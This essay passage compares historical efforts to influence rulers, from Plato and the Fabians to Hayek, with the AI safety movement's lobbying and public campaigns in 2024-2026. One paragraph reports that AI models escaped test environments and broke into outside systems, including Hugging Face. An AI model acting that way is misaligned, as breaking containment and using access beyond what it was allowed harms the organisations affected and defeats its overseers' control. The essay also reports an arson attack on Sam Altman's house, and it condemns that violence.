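The story comes from the seventh letter in *Plato's Letters*, addressed to the friends of Dion, a nobleman from Syracuse in Sicily, after his murder. As a young man in Athens, Plato hoped to go into politics. Then some of his acquaintances took power and behaved so badly that the previous government seemed good by comparison, and the democracy that replaced them executed his teacher, Socrates. Plato decided that every city was badly governed and would remain so until philosophers ruled or rulers took up philosophy.

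At about forty, Plato visited Syracuse, then ruled by a tyrant, and taught Dion, the keenest young student he had ever met. After the tyrant died, Dion persuaded his successor, the younger Dionysius, to invite Plato back. Plato worried because young men's enthusiasms change quickly. He went partly because he was ashamed of only talking and never acting, and partly because he thought that persuading "just one" man would achieve everything he wanted. The courting group in the worked example also relied on persuading a small number of people, in its case twenty.

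Plato found a court full of slander about Dion. Within about four months Dionysius accused Dion of plotting against him and sent him away in a small boat. He lodged Plato in the citadel, where no ship's captain would take him home without an order. Dionysius grew fond of Plato and wanted to be a closer friend to him than Dion was. But Plato had almost no influence over him, because Dionysius avoided studying philosophy. Courtiers had told him that Dion wanted to distract him with education and take over the state.

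Dionysius later sent a warship to fetch Plato again, with a letter implying that Dion's affairs would suffer if Plato refused. This time Plato tested Dionysius by describing how long and difficult the study of philosophy was. He expected a real philosopher to find this exciting and anyone else to give up or claim to know enough already. Dionysius said he had already learned the most important parts from other people. Plato's test worked like the harder of the two books in the earlier example, but it would have been more useful before the previous visit.

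The letter also compares an adviser to a doctor, who should tell a patient with ruinous habits to change them and should leave if he refuses. An adviser likewise should not stay with a ruler who only wants help getting what he desires. This is sensible, but the adviser has to know whether the ruler will listen, which can be hard to judge. Several of Plato's friends had written to praise Dionysius's progress in philosophy.

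Dion, the student Plato changed, returned to Syracuse and drove Dionysius out. But people there began to suspect that he wanted to be a tyrant himself, and two Athenian brothers he had befriended helped kill him. Plato wrote that by teaching Dion he had unknowingly helped bring down a tyranny. He still believed that Dion would have governed well.

Scholars dispute whether Plato wrote the letter. If he did, he was defending himself to people who kept asking why he had gone back to Syracuse, so his account needs the same caution as MIRI's review of its own outreach. If somebody else wrote it, it is weaker evidence of what happened there, but that doesn't affect whether its rule for advisers is sound.

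### Thomas More's two answers

In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More presents both sides of the argument in a conversation between a character called More and Raphael Hythloday, a traveller who has seen an ideal society on an imaginary island. The character More urges Hythloday to advise a king, since good advice at court could help a whole nation. Hythloday replies that philosophers have already given advice in their books, if only rulers would take it.

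In Thomas More's *Utopia*, Raphael Hythloday imagines joining the French king's council while it discusses how to keep Milan, recover Naples and buy off the Germans. If he said that France was already too large for one man to govern well, nobody would listen. He then imagines ministers who want to raise money by manipulating the coinage, pretending to prepare for war, and reviving forgotten laws to collect the fines. They would not listen either if he told the king that a king's safety depends on his people's wealth.

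The character More agrees that such speeches would fail and says an adviser shouldn't make them, because they would be like reciting a tragedy in the middle of a comedy, which only spoils the play. But he doesn't think the adviser should give up, just as a sailor doesn't abandon ship in a storm because he can't control the wind. An adviser who can't make things go well should use tact to see that they go "as little ill as possible". On the French council, for example, he might argue for postponing the invasion of Italy until the next year without opposing the invasion itself.

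Hythloday answers that courts do not allow this. A man who approves of a wicked plan without enthusiasm looks like a spy or a traitor, so he has to praise it. The other councillors are more likely to corrupt him than he is to improve them. Even if he stays honest, others will blame him for what the council does.

Hythloday is probably right about some courts and wrong about others. He had once presented his ideas to an English cardinal, whose courtiers despised them until they saw that the cardinal did not, and then applauded. Hythloday tells this story to show that courtiers are flatterers, but it also shows that one open-minded, powerful man can get an idea a hearing. Hythloday also never asks who would sit on the king's council in his place. The character More's advice has a different weakness, because an adviser can always tell himself that things would have gone worse without him. The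 real More later became Henry VIII's Lord Chancellor, and the king had him executed in 1535.

Open Philanthropy's reason for wanting a seat on OpenAI's board was close to the character More's, and its critics' complaint was close to Hythloday's.

### Kant's secret article

Immanuel Kant thought philosophers should stay out of government. In 1796 he added a *Second Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*, his essay on how states could end war. In its one "secret article", he wrote that states armed for war should consult philosophers about the conditions for peace. Kant explained, with some irony, that the article had to be secret because a government would find it humiliating to ask its subjects for instruction. The government could still consult philosophers without admitting it, by letting them speak in public.

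Kant neither expected kings to become philosophers nor wanted them to, because power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". If he was right, a movement's members may lose the judgement that made their advice worth having once they hold office. Kant wanted governments to hear philosophers as well as their lawyers, but not to prefer the philosophers' principles to the lawyers' decisions.

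However, being allowed to speak does not ensure that rulers will listen. A government could allow every essay on peace and read none of them, and Hythloday made the same complaint about books. If power spoils judgement, rulers may also be bad at recognising good advice. Kant's remedy works best where people other than the ruler are listening and can put pressure on him.

He also said that philosophers were above suspicion because they were by nature incapable of plotting and lobbying. Dionysius's courtiers did not believe this about Plato. Effective altruists and rationalists do lobby, so they can't claim to be above suspicion on these grounds. Richard Ngo gives a similar explanation for the backlash against AI safety.

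### The Fabian Society

Plato, More and Kant were mostly concerned with kings. By the 1880s, people in Britain who wanted to change government policy could also try to influence parties, newspapers and a growing number of voters. The Fabian Society, a small group of middle-class socialists, tried to influence all three.

According to Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2018), the founders of the Fabian Society broke away from the Fellowship of the New Life because they disagreed with its members' hope of reforming society by first reforming themselves. The playwright George Bernard Shaw, who joined the Society soon afterwards, joked that the founders thought the revolution would take too long if they had to become perfect first.

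The Fabians then argued about whether to teach or enter politics. At a meeting in September 1886, the designer and writer William Morris, a guest from a rival group, proposed that socialists' first duty was to educate people, and that taking part in parliament would force them into compromises that obscured their principles. He lost by 40 votes to 27, according to *The Fabian Society*, a history Shaw wrote for the members in 1892.

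The Fabians called their method permeation, but disagreed about what it meant. Bevir (1996), in *Fabianism, permeation and Independent Labour*, found that Shaw wanted to draw the Radicals, the Liberal Party's left wing, into a new party, whereas Sidney Webb wanted to give expert advice to the people already in charge. Webb thought that nothing happened in England without the consent of a practical, intellectual class in London of fewer than 2,000 people, which would be a reason to cultivate the powerful.

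*Varieties of Permeation*, Mark Bevir's longer account, describes how Webb went about it. He sent a draft bill for an eight-hour working day to one of the Liberal Party's managers, and a pamphlet on property leases to every Liberal MP just before a debate on them. He and Beatrice Webb, whom he married in 1892, also cultivated rising Liberals such as H. H. Asquith, a future prime minister. But the Liberal MP John Morley told another socialist that, although he sympathised, he couldn't look into social questions because his constituents weren't interested in them. *Varieties of Permeation* shows that Webb concluded Fabians should join local Liberal associations and get their ordinary members to pass resolutions, which Morley, one of Webb's 2,000, would have to notice.

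The Liberals won the 1892 election and then disappointed Sidney Webb. The next year he and Shaw published an attack on the government, calling on workers to leave the Liberals and on trade unions to raise £30,000 for fifty candidates of their own. Ministers who had been friendly took offence, and some Liberal members resigned from the Fabian Society. Beatrice Webb came to think the attack was a mistake. The Fabians' permeation of the Liberal Party had lasted about six years. Sidney Webb had kept his access only while he kept his criticism fairly quiet, and advisers to AI companies may face the same choice between access and open criticism.

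The Fabians had also seen a patron's money damage a rival. In 1885 the Conservatives secretly paid for two London candidates from the Social Democratic Federation, a Marxist group, to take votes from the Liberals. Shaw reckoned that the candidates got 57 votes in total, at a cost of about £8 per vote. Until then, politicians had thought the Federation might be powerful. Shaw didn't consider the money immoral, but he thought taking it was a huge tactical mistake, because it showed how weak the socialists were and disgusted the Radicals they needed to win over.

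The best-known gift to the Fabians was a bequest from a member, Henry Hutchinson, part of which Webb used to found the London School of Economics in 1895. Hutchinson couldn't later withdraw his support, as a living donor such as Dustin Moskovitz can. Goddard and Hatwal (2012), in *Labour history uncut*, credit the school with making the Fabians important enough to help set up, in 1900, the committee that became the Labour Party. They admit that they aren't historians, and they describe the trade unions as the main force behind the party.

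Some Fabians held office themselves. The Victorian Web's *Educate, Agitate, Organize* reports that Webb and five others won seats on the London County Council in 1892, where they pressed for public ownership of utilities and trams, better wages for the city's workers and free education. In 1917 Webb drafted the clause that committed Labour to public ownership, and the party adopted it the next year. By 1945, 61 years after the Society's founding, its members included the prime minister, Clement Attlee, nine of his cabinet and most of Labour's 394 MPs. Labour won a large majority that year and began to build the welfare state. Dissent's *Power Politics and the Labour Party* (1952), a republished essay from that period, called the welfare state the early Fabians' monument, though the essay first appeared in a book of Fabian essays.

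The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that the Fabians owed much of their reputation to good publicity. In 1892 a tenth of the Society's male members were journalists. Past Tense summarises his case:

- They claimed to have defeated Marxism in Britain, but it had never been strong there.
- They claimed to have inspired the Labour Party, but had opposed an independent workers' party and joined in only when their other projects failed.
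- They claimed to have laid the foundations of the welfare state, but governments respected their research and rarely adopted their proposals. The Liberal reforms that began in 1906 owed more to a different group of left-wing Liberals, some of whom the Fabians had driven away.

Bevir thinks both sides in this dispute are wrong to treat the Fabians as if they had a single strategy. Many, including Shaw, wanted an independent party but doubted that anyone would pay for it. "It is one thing to make people shout and another to make them pay," Shaw wrote in the Society's manifesto for the 1892 election. The party became possible when the unions paid for it. G. D. H. Cole, an early member and later a critic, took a middle position, quoted in Sullivan's *Fabianism*. He thought the Society had not been a working-class movement but had helped create a working-class party.

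The membership figures for 1945 are weak evidence for the Fabians' influence, because ambitious Labour politicians had good reasons to join by then, which would be another selection effect. The Marxist writer Chris Harman accepts that the early Fabians had little influence on the labour movement, but thinks their ideas became important after 1926, when union leaders and Labour MPs needed a theory to justify the cautious reforms they already favoured. If so, the Fabian pamphlets mattered because they were available when powerful people had a use for them.

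The Fabians' record also bears on whether the elite's advisers deserve their influence. They imagined a socialism run by expert managers much like themselves. The Fabians were clever, well informed and careful with facts, yet Shaw and the Webbs later admired Stalin's Soviet Union, misjudging one of the most important political questions of their time.

### Hayek and the dealers in ideas

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist at the London School of Economics, wanted to defeat socialism by copying how it had won. In 1944 he published *The Road to Serfdom*, which argued that economic planning leads to tyranny. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1999) reports that its American publisher reprinted it three times in three weeks, and that a book club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version. But academics grew cooler towards him, and Labour came to power in Britain in 1945.

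In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek argued that conservatives had failed because they tried to persuade voters directly. He thought socialism had begun as a theory, which intellectuals spent decades persuading workers to adopt. By intellectuals he meant "secondhand dealers in ideas", such as teachers, journalists, ministers, broadcasters, novelists and cartoonists. They need not be original or especially clever, but almost everyone depends on them for news of anything outside their own work, so they decide which ideas the public hears about.

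Hayek thought that intellectuals' employers could do little to control them. A newspaper with a capitalist owner could still spread socialist opinions, because its journalists followed their own convictions whenever they had a choice. He thought that once the more active intellectuals had accepted a set of beliefs, everyone else would follow almost automatically.

Hayek explained the popularity of socialism among able intellectuals partly as a selection effect. A gifted person who is content with society can go into business, the law or government. Someone who wants to change it has fewer routes to power, so writing and teaching are more attractive. He thought socialism also appealed to intellectuals because it offered a picture of a future society, and they prefer broad visions to technical detail. He wanted liberals, in the older sense of people who favour free markets and limited government,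 to offer a utopia of their own.

Hayek's advice on powerful people was the opposite of the LessWrong commenter's. He argued that a liberal economist could influence current policy because politicians and businessmen thought him practical, but would lose that standing if he speculated about general principles. If the economist accepted the businessmen's support, he would probably discredit himself with the intellectuals who had to spread his ideas. Hayek wanted leaders who would "resist the blandishments of power and influence".

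Hayek thought intellectuals accept ideas that fit their general outlook without examining them closely. He wanted to change that outlook rather than teach them to examine ideas better, so this was not a plan for spreading rationality. His evidence was his own reading of history, and if Hobsbawm is right that the unions mattered more than the Fabians, the British part supports him less than he thought.

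In 1947 Hayek invited a few dozen economists, historians and philosophers to Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland, where they founded the Mont Pelerin Society to discuss how to revive liberal ideas. Swiss business donors helped pay for the meeting, and the Volker Fund, an American foundation created by a furniture wholesaler, paid for the American guests' travel. Because the money supported discussion among scholars, it compromised the Society less than working for a politician would have. It is as hard to tell whether these donors steered the Society as it is with modern funders.

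The think tanks aimed at a wider audience. Antony Fisher, who made his fortune in chicken farming, had read a condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom*. By his account, Hayek told him to stay out of politics and try to reach intellectuals. In 1955 Fisher founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, which published short books on markets for students, teachers and journalists and took donations from companies. The institute still promotes Hayek's essay, and its edition, IEA (2016), has a foreword by Edwin Feulner, who helped found the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

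In 1979, thirty years after the essay, Margaret Thatcher became prime minister and began to put many of these ideas into practice. Fisher's institute had influenced her ally Keith Joseph, and in 1974 the two of them had set up their own think tank. The think tanks therefore reached some politicians directly, as well as through the press and universities.

Economic trouble may also explain the shift toward free markets. British inflation exceeded 20% in 1975, and many people concluded that the old policies had stopped working. A Labour government started cutting spending in 1976, when it needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund. In New Zealand, a Labour government elected in 1984 freed markets on a large scale. These governments faced similar economic problems and might have moved in the same direction without Hayek, although his allies had made sure that a worked-out alternative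 was ready.

The order of events also does not fit his theory very well. In 1981, 364 economists signed a letter to *The Times* opposing Thatcher's economic policy, so the government changed course before it had won over much of the profession. In *Intellectuals and Libertarianism*, Smith thinks that fewer intellectuals probably support outright socialism now than in 1949. That is a libertarian writer's impression, and even if it is correct, the policy change may have caused some of the change in opinion.

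### The groups that failed

The Fabians and the Mont Pelerin Society are well known because policy eventually moved their way. It is hard to tell from successful groups alone how often their methods work. Suppose that 50 small societies had tried to influence British politics in the 1880s, and two had ended up with friends in the cabinet. A historian who studied only those two would find that they wrote pamphlets, cultivated ministers and waited patiently, but the other 48 might have done the same.

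A fair test would start with all the societies that existed in a given year, including those that soon closed, and record what each tried. It would also have to account for luck. In early 1885, a sympathetic donor might well have chosen the Social Democratic Federation over the Fabians, since the Federation was better known.

Neither movement tried to teach reasoning in general. The Fabians would have counted it as a failure if a reader had studied their statistics carefully and become a Conservative, and Hayek would have felt the same about a teacher who read his essay and remained a socialist. Both movements were engaged in advocacy, as defined earlier. Their records can help in deciding whether to approach ministers, journalists or voters, but they are poor evidence on whether better reasoning changes history. The Fellowship of the New Life, now remembered mainly as the group the Fabians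 left, is a closer comparison because it at least wanted its members to improve themselves first.

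## Persuading the public directly

Like the Fabians and Hayek, some groups worried about AI now try to persuade people of a particular conclusion. They tell voters and legislators that superintelligence, an AI more capable than people at almost everything, could kill everyone, and they call for a ban on building it.

Advocacy of this kind tests whether a movement needs the other two routes. If a backbench MP can grasp the danger in half an hour, the movement doesn't have to improve people's reasoning first. If enough legislators hear about the danger from constituents and from one another, the movement may not need powerful friends either.

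### MIRI's return to outreach

In 2013 MIRI had decided that the inferential distance was too great for it to persuade strangers, but its 2024 strategy put policy and communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He added that policymakers had begun to discuss that risk since the release of ChatGPT, and that the discussion had improved. MIRI would therefore work towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI and, to that end, explain its reasons to a broad audience.

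Many effective altruists welcomed the change. One of them wondered whether staff MIRI had hired for their technical ability could do such different work. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. The second effect could be large, since a student who hears from MIRI that research will come too late has a good reason to study something else.

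In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title gives the book's conclusion, whereas readers of Yudkowsky's earlier essays had to work through hundreds of pages on probability and bias. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Soares toured to promote the book and spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In February he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Seven months after that meeting, Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He had been campaigning against AI companies since the previous year, so he might have done so without the meeting.

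Yudkowsky's shorter writing has also changed a few lives. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the danger of AI to ordinary people. He needed no training in reasoning to be persuaded, though he is only one of many readers.

### How simple the conclusion is

A researcher who left MIRI around 2017 to return to academia has argued ever since that most people can easily understand the danger from AI. The researcher had explained it to Uber drivers, academics and strangers at social events, and the shortest version was that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. The researcher also felt that people on LessWrong disliked hearing that outsiders might help.

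Another LessWrong user agreed that the core argument is simple but thought the replies to common objections are complicated. People may say that such an AI is centuries away, that software can't affect the physical world, or that making it safe will be easy, and each answer requires unfamiliar reasoning. Many people are also easily persuaded that aliens regularly visit Earth, so someone who agrees about AI after a short conversation may profess a belief they would never act on. Worse, they may understand that AI is important but not why it is dangerous. The user's example was OpenAI, whose founders at first hoped to make AI safe by giving it to everyone.

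Later events have undercut some of these objections. Dustin Moskovitz once assumed that developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into three organisations' systems. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a contractor that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

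After that summer, campaigners no longer had to persuade anyone that AI systems can do damage their makers did not intend. They still had to explain why a break-in at one company should make people fear for all of humanity, which the news reports did not explain. As AI becomes more capable, the public needs less explanation, so a readership trained in reasoning becomes less valuable to the movement. But the later the evidence arrives, the less time there is to act on it.

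Richard Ngo described a similar change in a talk to effective altruists in Boston, published in 2025. He divided the movement's history into three waves. In the first, until about 2013, a few people worked out the ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and raised money. In the third, which includes ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, the movement's actions began to affect whole countries. He expected that as AI grows more powerful, nearly everyone will come to care about AI safety, beginning with the most far-sighted researchers. If so, the movement needs to worry less about finding supporters and more about what those supporters will do. He compared its members to first responders, who are essential early on but make a mess if they try to do the whole job.

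### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group, has tested direct persuasion most systematically. Since late 2024 its staff have written to British legislators without introductions, met those who agreed, explained the risk of extinction and asked each one to sign a public statement. They later ask supportive legislators for a speech, an amendment or a bill. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) describes the campaign as raising awareness first and discussing a ban once legislators understand the problem.

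This kind of lobbying differs from befriending the powerful because each meeting ends with a specific request, and anyone can check whether the legislator agreed to it. The group can succeed even if the legislator never speaks to its staff again.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) gives the fullest count of signatures. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Staff had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after meeting them. Roughly three people did this work for sixteen months, so each gathered about 31 signatures per year.

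lgonza and a co-writer compared this with other British campaigns:

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved legislators | 16 months |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs, on a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years |

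They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and cheapest of these campaigns, but the ranking depends on whether one counts all signatories or only MPs. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. The People's Pledge won nearly twice as many MPs in less time, although it had a sympathetic press and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. Both writers belong to a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They disclosed this and published their comparison for criticism.

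The 48.5% is also subject to the selection effect, because it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd will rarely give up half an hour to hear about it, so the rate among all legislators would be far lower.

Signing was also fairly easy, because the statement did not endorse a ban. Signatories agreed that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. However, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban in September 2026. That is not far below the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, so many legislators were evidently willing to go further.

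ControlAI also tried to reach the public. ControlAI (2026) reports that its work led to 14 videos with online creators who have over 20 million subscribers between them, and that more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. lgonza estimates that 10,000 or more emails from British subscribers produced only five to ten signatures, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings worked far better, though some emails may have helped to win a meeting, which this estimate would miss.

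A US group with the equivalent of just over one full-time worker met 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. The group had no donors to offer and, as in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, mostly met staff.

Backbenchers also control fewer decisions than ministers. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and lgonza acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. But if the government decides AI policy after hearing mainly from companies, a hundred sympathetic backbenchers may change little.

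ControlAI also relies on patrons. Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI* names Jaan Tallinn as one of its backers. His support pays for briefings that don't require his personal involvement, so the legislators need not know or like him, but he could still withdraw that support.

The briefings also rely on other people's reputations. ControlAI's statement begins with warnings from Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer whom ControlAI supported, led a Lords debate on a moratorium in January 2026. The next month he argued for one in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, citing the government's AI Security Institute, the head of MI5 and Dario Amodei. A busy legislator can reasonably rely on experts, but Hunt would lose most of his case if those experts changed their minds. Someone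 who had checked the argument step by step, as Tallinn did, would be harder to sway in either direction.

### The risk of a partisan split

The LessWrong reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* who expected attention to split the parties over AI safety blamed social sorting. Party loyalty now coincides with so many of Americans' other identities that when one party takes up a cause, the other's supporters have a reason to reject it. This is a serious obstacle in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Suppose 65 senators mildly favour a rule on AI, but so few voters care that it never reaches a vote. A campaign then makes it famous as a Democratic cause. The rule gets its vote but fails, because Republicans now oppose it and the Democrats won only 56 seats in November 2026.

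Ngo predicted a different split. Some people fear that AI will let small groups do enormous damage, for example with biological weapons, so they want central control. Others fear that a few officials or companies will control AI and use it to control everyone else, so they want power spread widely. He associated the first fear with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and worried that the two camps would end up at war. One reader objected that the American left has spent years attacking the power of large technology companies.

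Sanders's bill supports that reader's view. Its stated aim, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, is to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", which combines both fears. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as a proposal by leading progressives, and President Trump opposes international controls on AI.

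Other evidence points away from a split. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, pointed out that signatories of an October 2025 letter calling for a ban ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, to Susan Rice, who advised Obama. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says Vice President J. D. Vance has told AI companies to stop if they are "building Frankenstein". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. By the end of 2026, American politicians had begun to divide over AI but voters mostly had not. Voters often follow their party's leaders, so this may not last.

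### How the message changes as it spreads

Most people who dislike AI are not worried about extinction. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Sherman wants campaigners to start with what people do worry about, such as their children, their jobs and the data centre behind the school, and then move on to extinction. But Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will eventually drop the most important one and damage experts' credibility with officials.

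The 2026 elections gave some support to Leicht. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 33 of roughly 45 local measures restricting data centres passed, but mainly because of utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A company can meet these objections by paying for its own power and moving its servers somewhere quieter, without changing its AI.

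The word "superintelligence" now has several meanings. The British bill defines it as any AI that could seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the authorities. The American bill defines it as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules, which is far broader than a ban on superintelligence. Trump, who thinks AI has a branding problem, now calls the whole technology "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

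Ngo warned the movement that a cause with good intentions can do great harm once it is large. He claimed that environmentalists had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, though he asked listeners to discount his strongest statements by about a fifth. AI safety campaigners might similarly win rules that make safety techniques harder to use, or that make control over AI easier to seize by concentrating it. This concern doesn't depend on his account of environmentalism, because a badly worded law may last for decades and is harder to correct than an essay.

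### Violence

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in. Transformer reports that he had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and had posted 34 messages over about two years in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

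Larger audiences contain more people who would turn to violence. If, for illustration, one listener in five million would do so, a message that reaches 100,000 people will probably reach none of them, while one that reaches 20 million will reach about four. A message that everyone will soon die gives such people a stronger justification for violence than most causes do. Small audiences can also include violent people, as the Zizians showed.

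Transformer answers that climate activists have described a threat to civilisation for decades without the violence one might expect, and that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. This is plausible but depends on what the organisers say. Sherman lost his job at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, little more than two weeks after it hired him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

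### Insiders and outsiders in 2026

When the summer's break-ins became news, ControlAI already had a list of sympathetic legislators and had given the prime minister's office a draft bill. Its staff also drafted the bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced on 8 September to ban superintelligence in Britain. Like Hayek's allies in the 1970s, ControlAI was prepared to act when events made people willing to listen.

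But much of the alarm came from inside the AI companies. In July, staff signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) notes that politicians could no longer easily dismiss such calls as the opinion of outsiders.

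The campaigners and the executives wanted different things. Miotti thought slowing down would do nothing to prevent extinction and only a worldwide ban would prevent it. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Tom's Hardware describes it as a promise to "self-police". The promise can relieve public pressure while requiring little of the companies, though it also gives campaigners a commitment to hold them to.

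The British government declined to support Sobel's bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that backbenchers' bills rarely become law. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, was due to open the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

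Eleven days later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He said that controlling it would be Britain's main goal when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and that he wanted members to sign a "Manchester compact" that November. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he relied on the AI Security Institute's view that capabilities could outrun human control. Legislators who had signed ControlAI's letter had asked him to use the G20 in this way, but his own experts had also given him reasons to do so, and nobody outside his office can say how much each contributed.

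The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Wiblin, who wants strict rules on AI, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth largest cause of their win. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. With 56 senators, the Democrats need four Republicans to bring a bill to a vote, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House, which Wiblin considers very hard.

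He expects narrower measures to do better, such as protecting AI companies' models from theft and strengthening the export controls on chips that Muehlhauser credited to insiders. Voters angry about AI may therefore have elected a Congress that passes what those insiders had long wanted, while the ban that campaigners asked for stays in committee.
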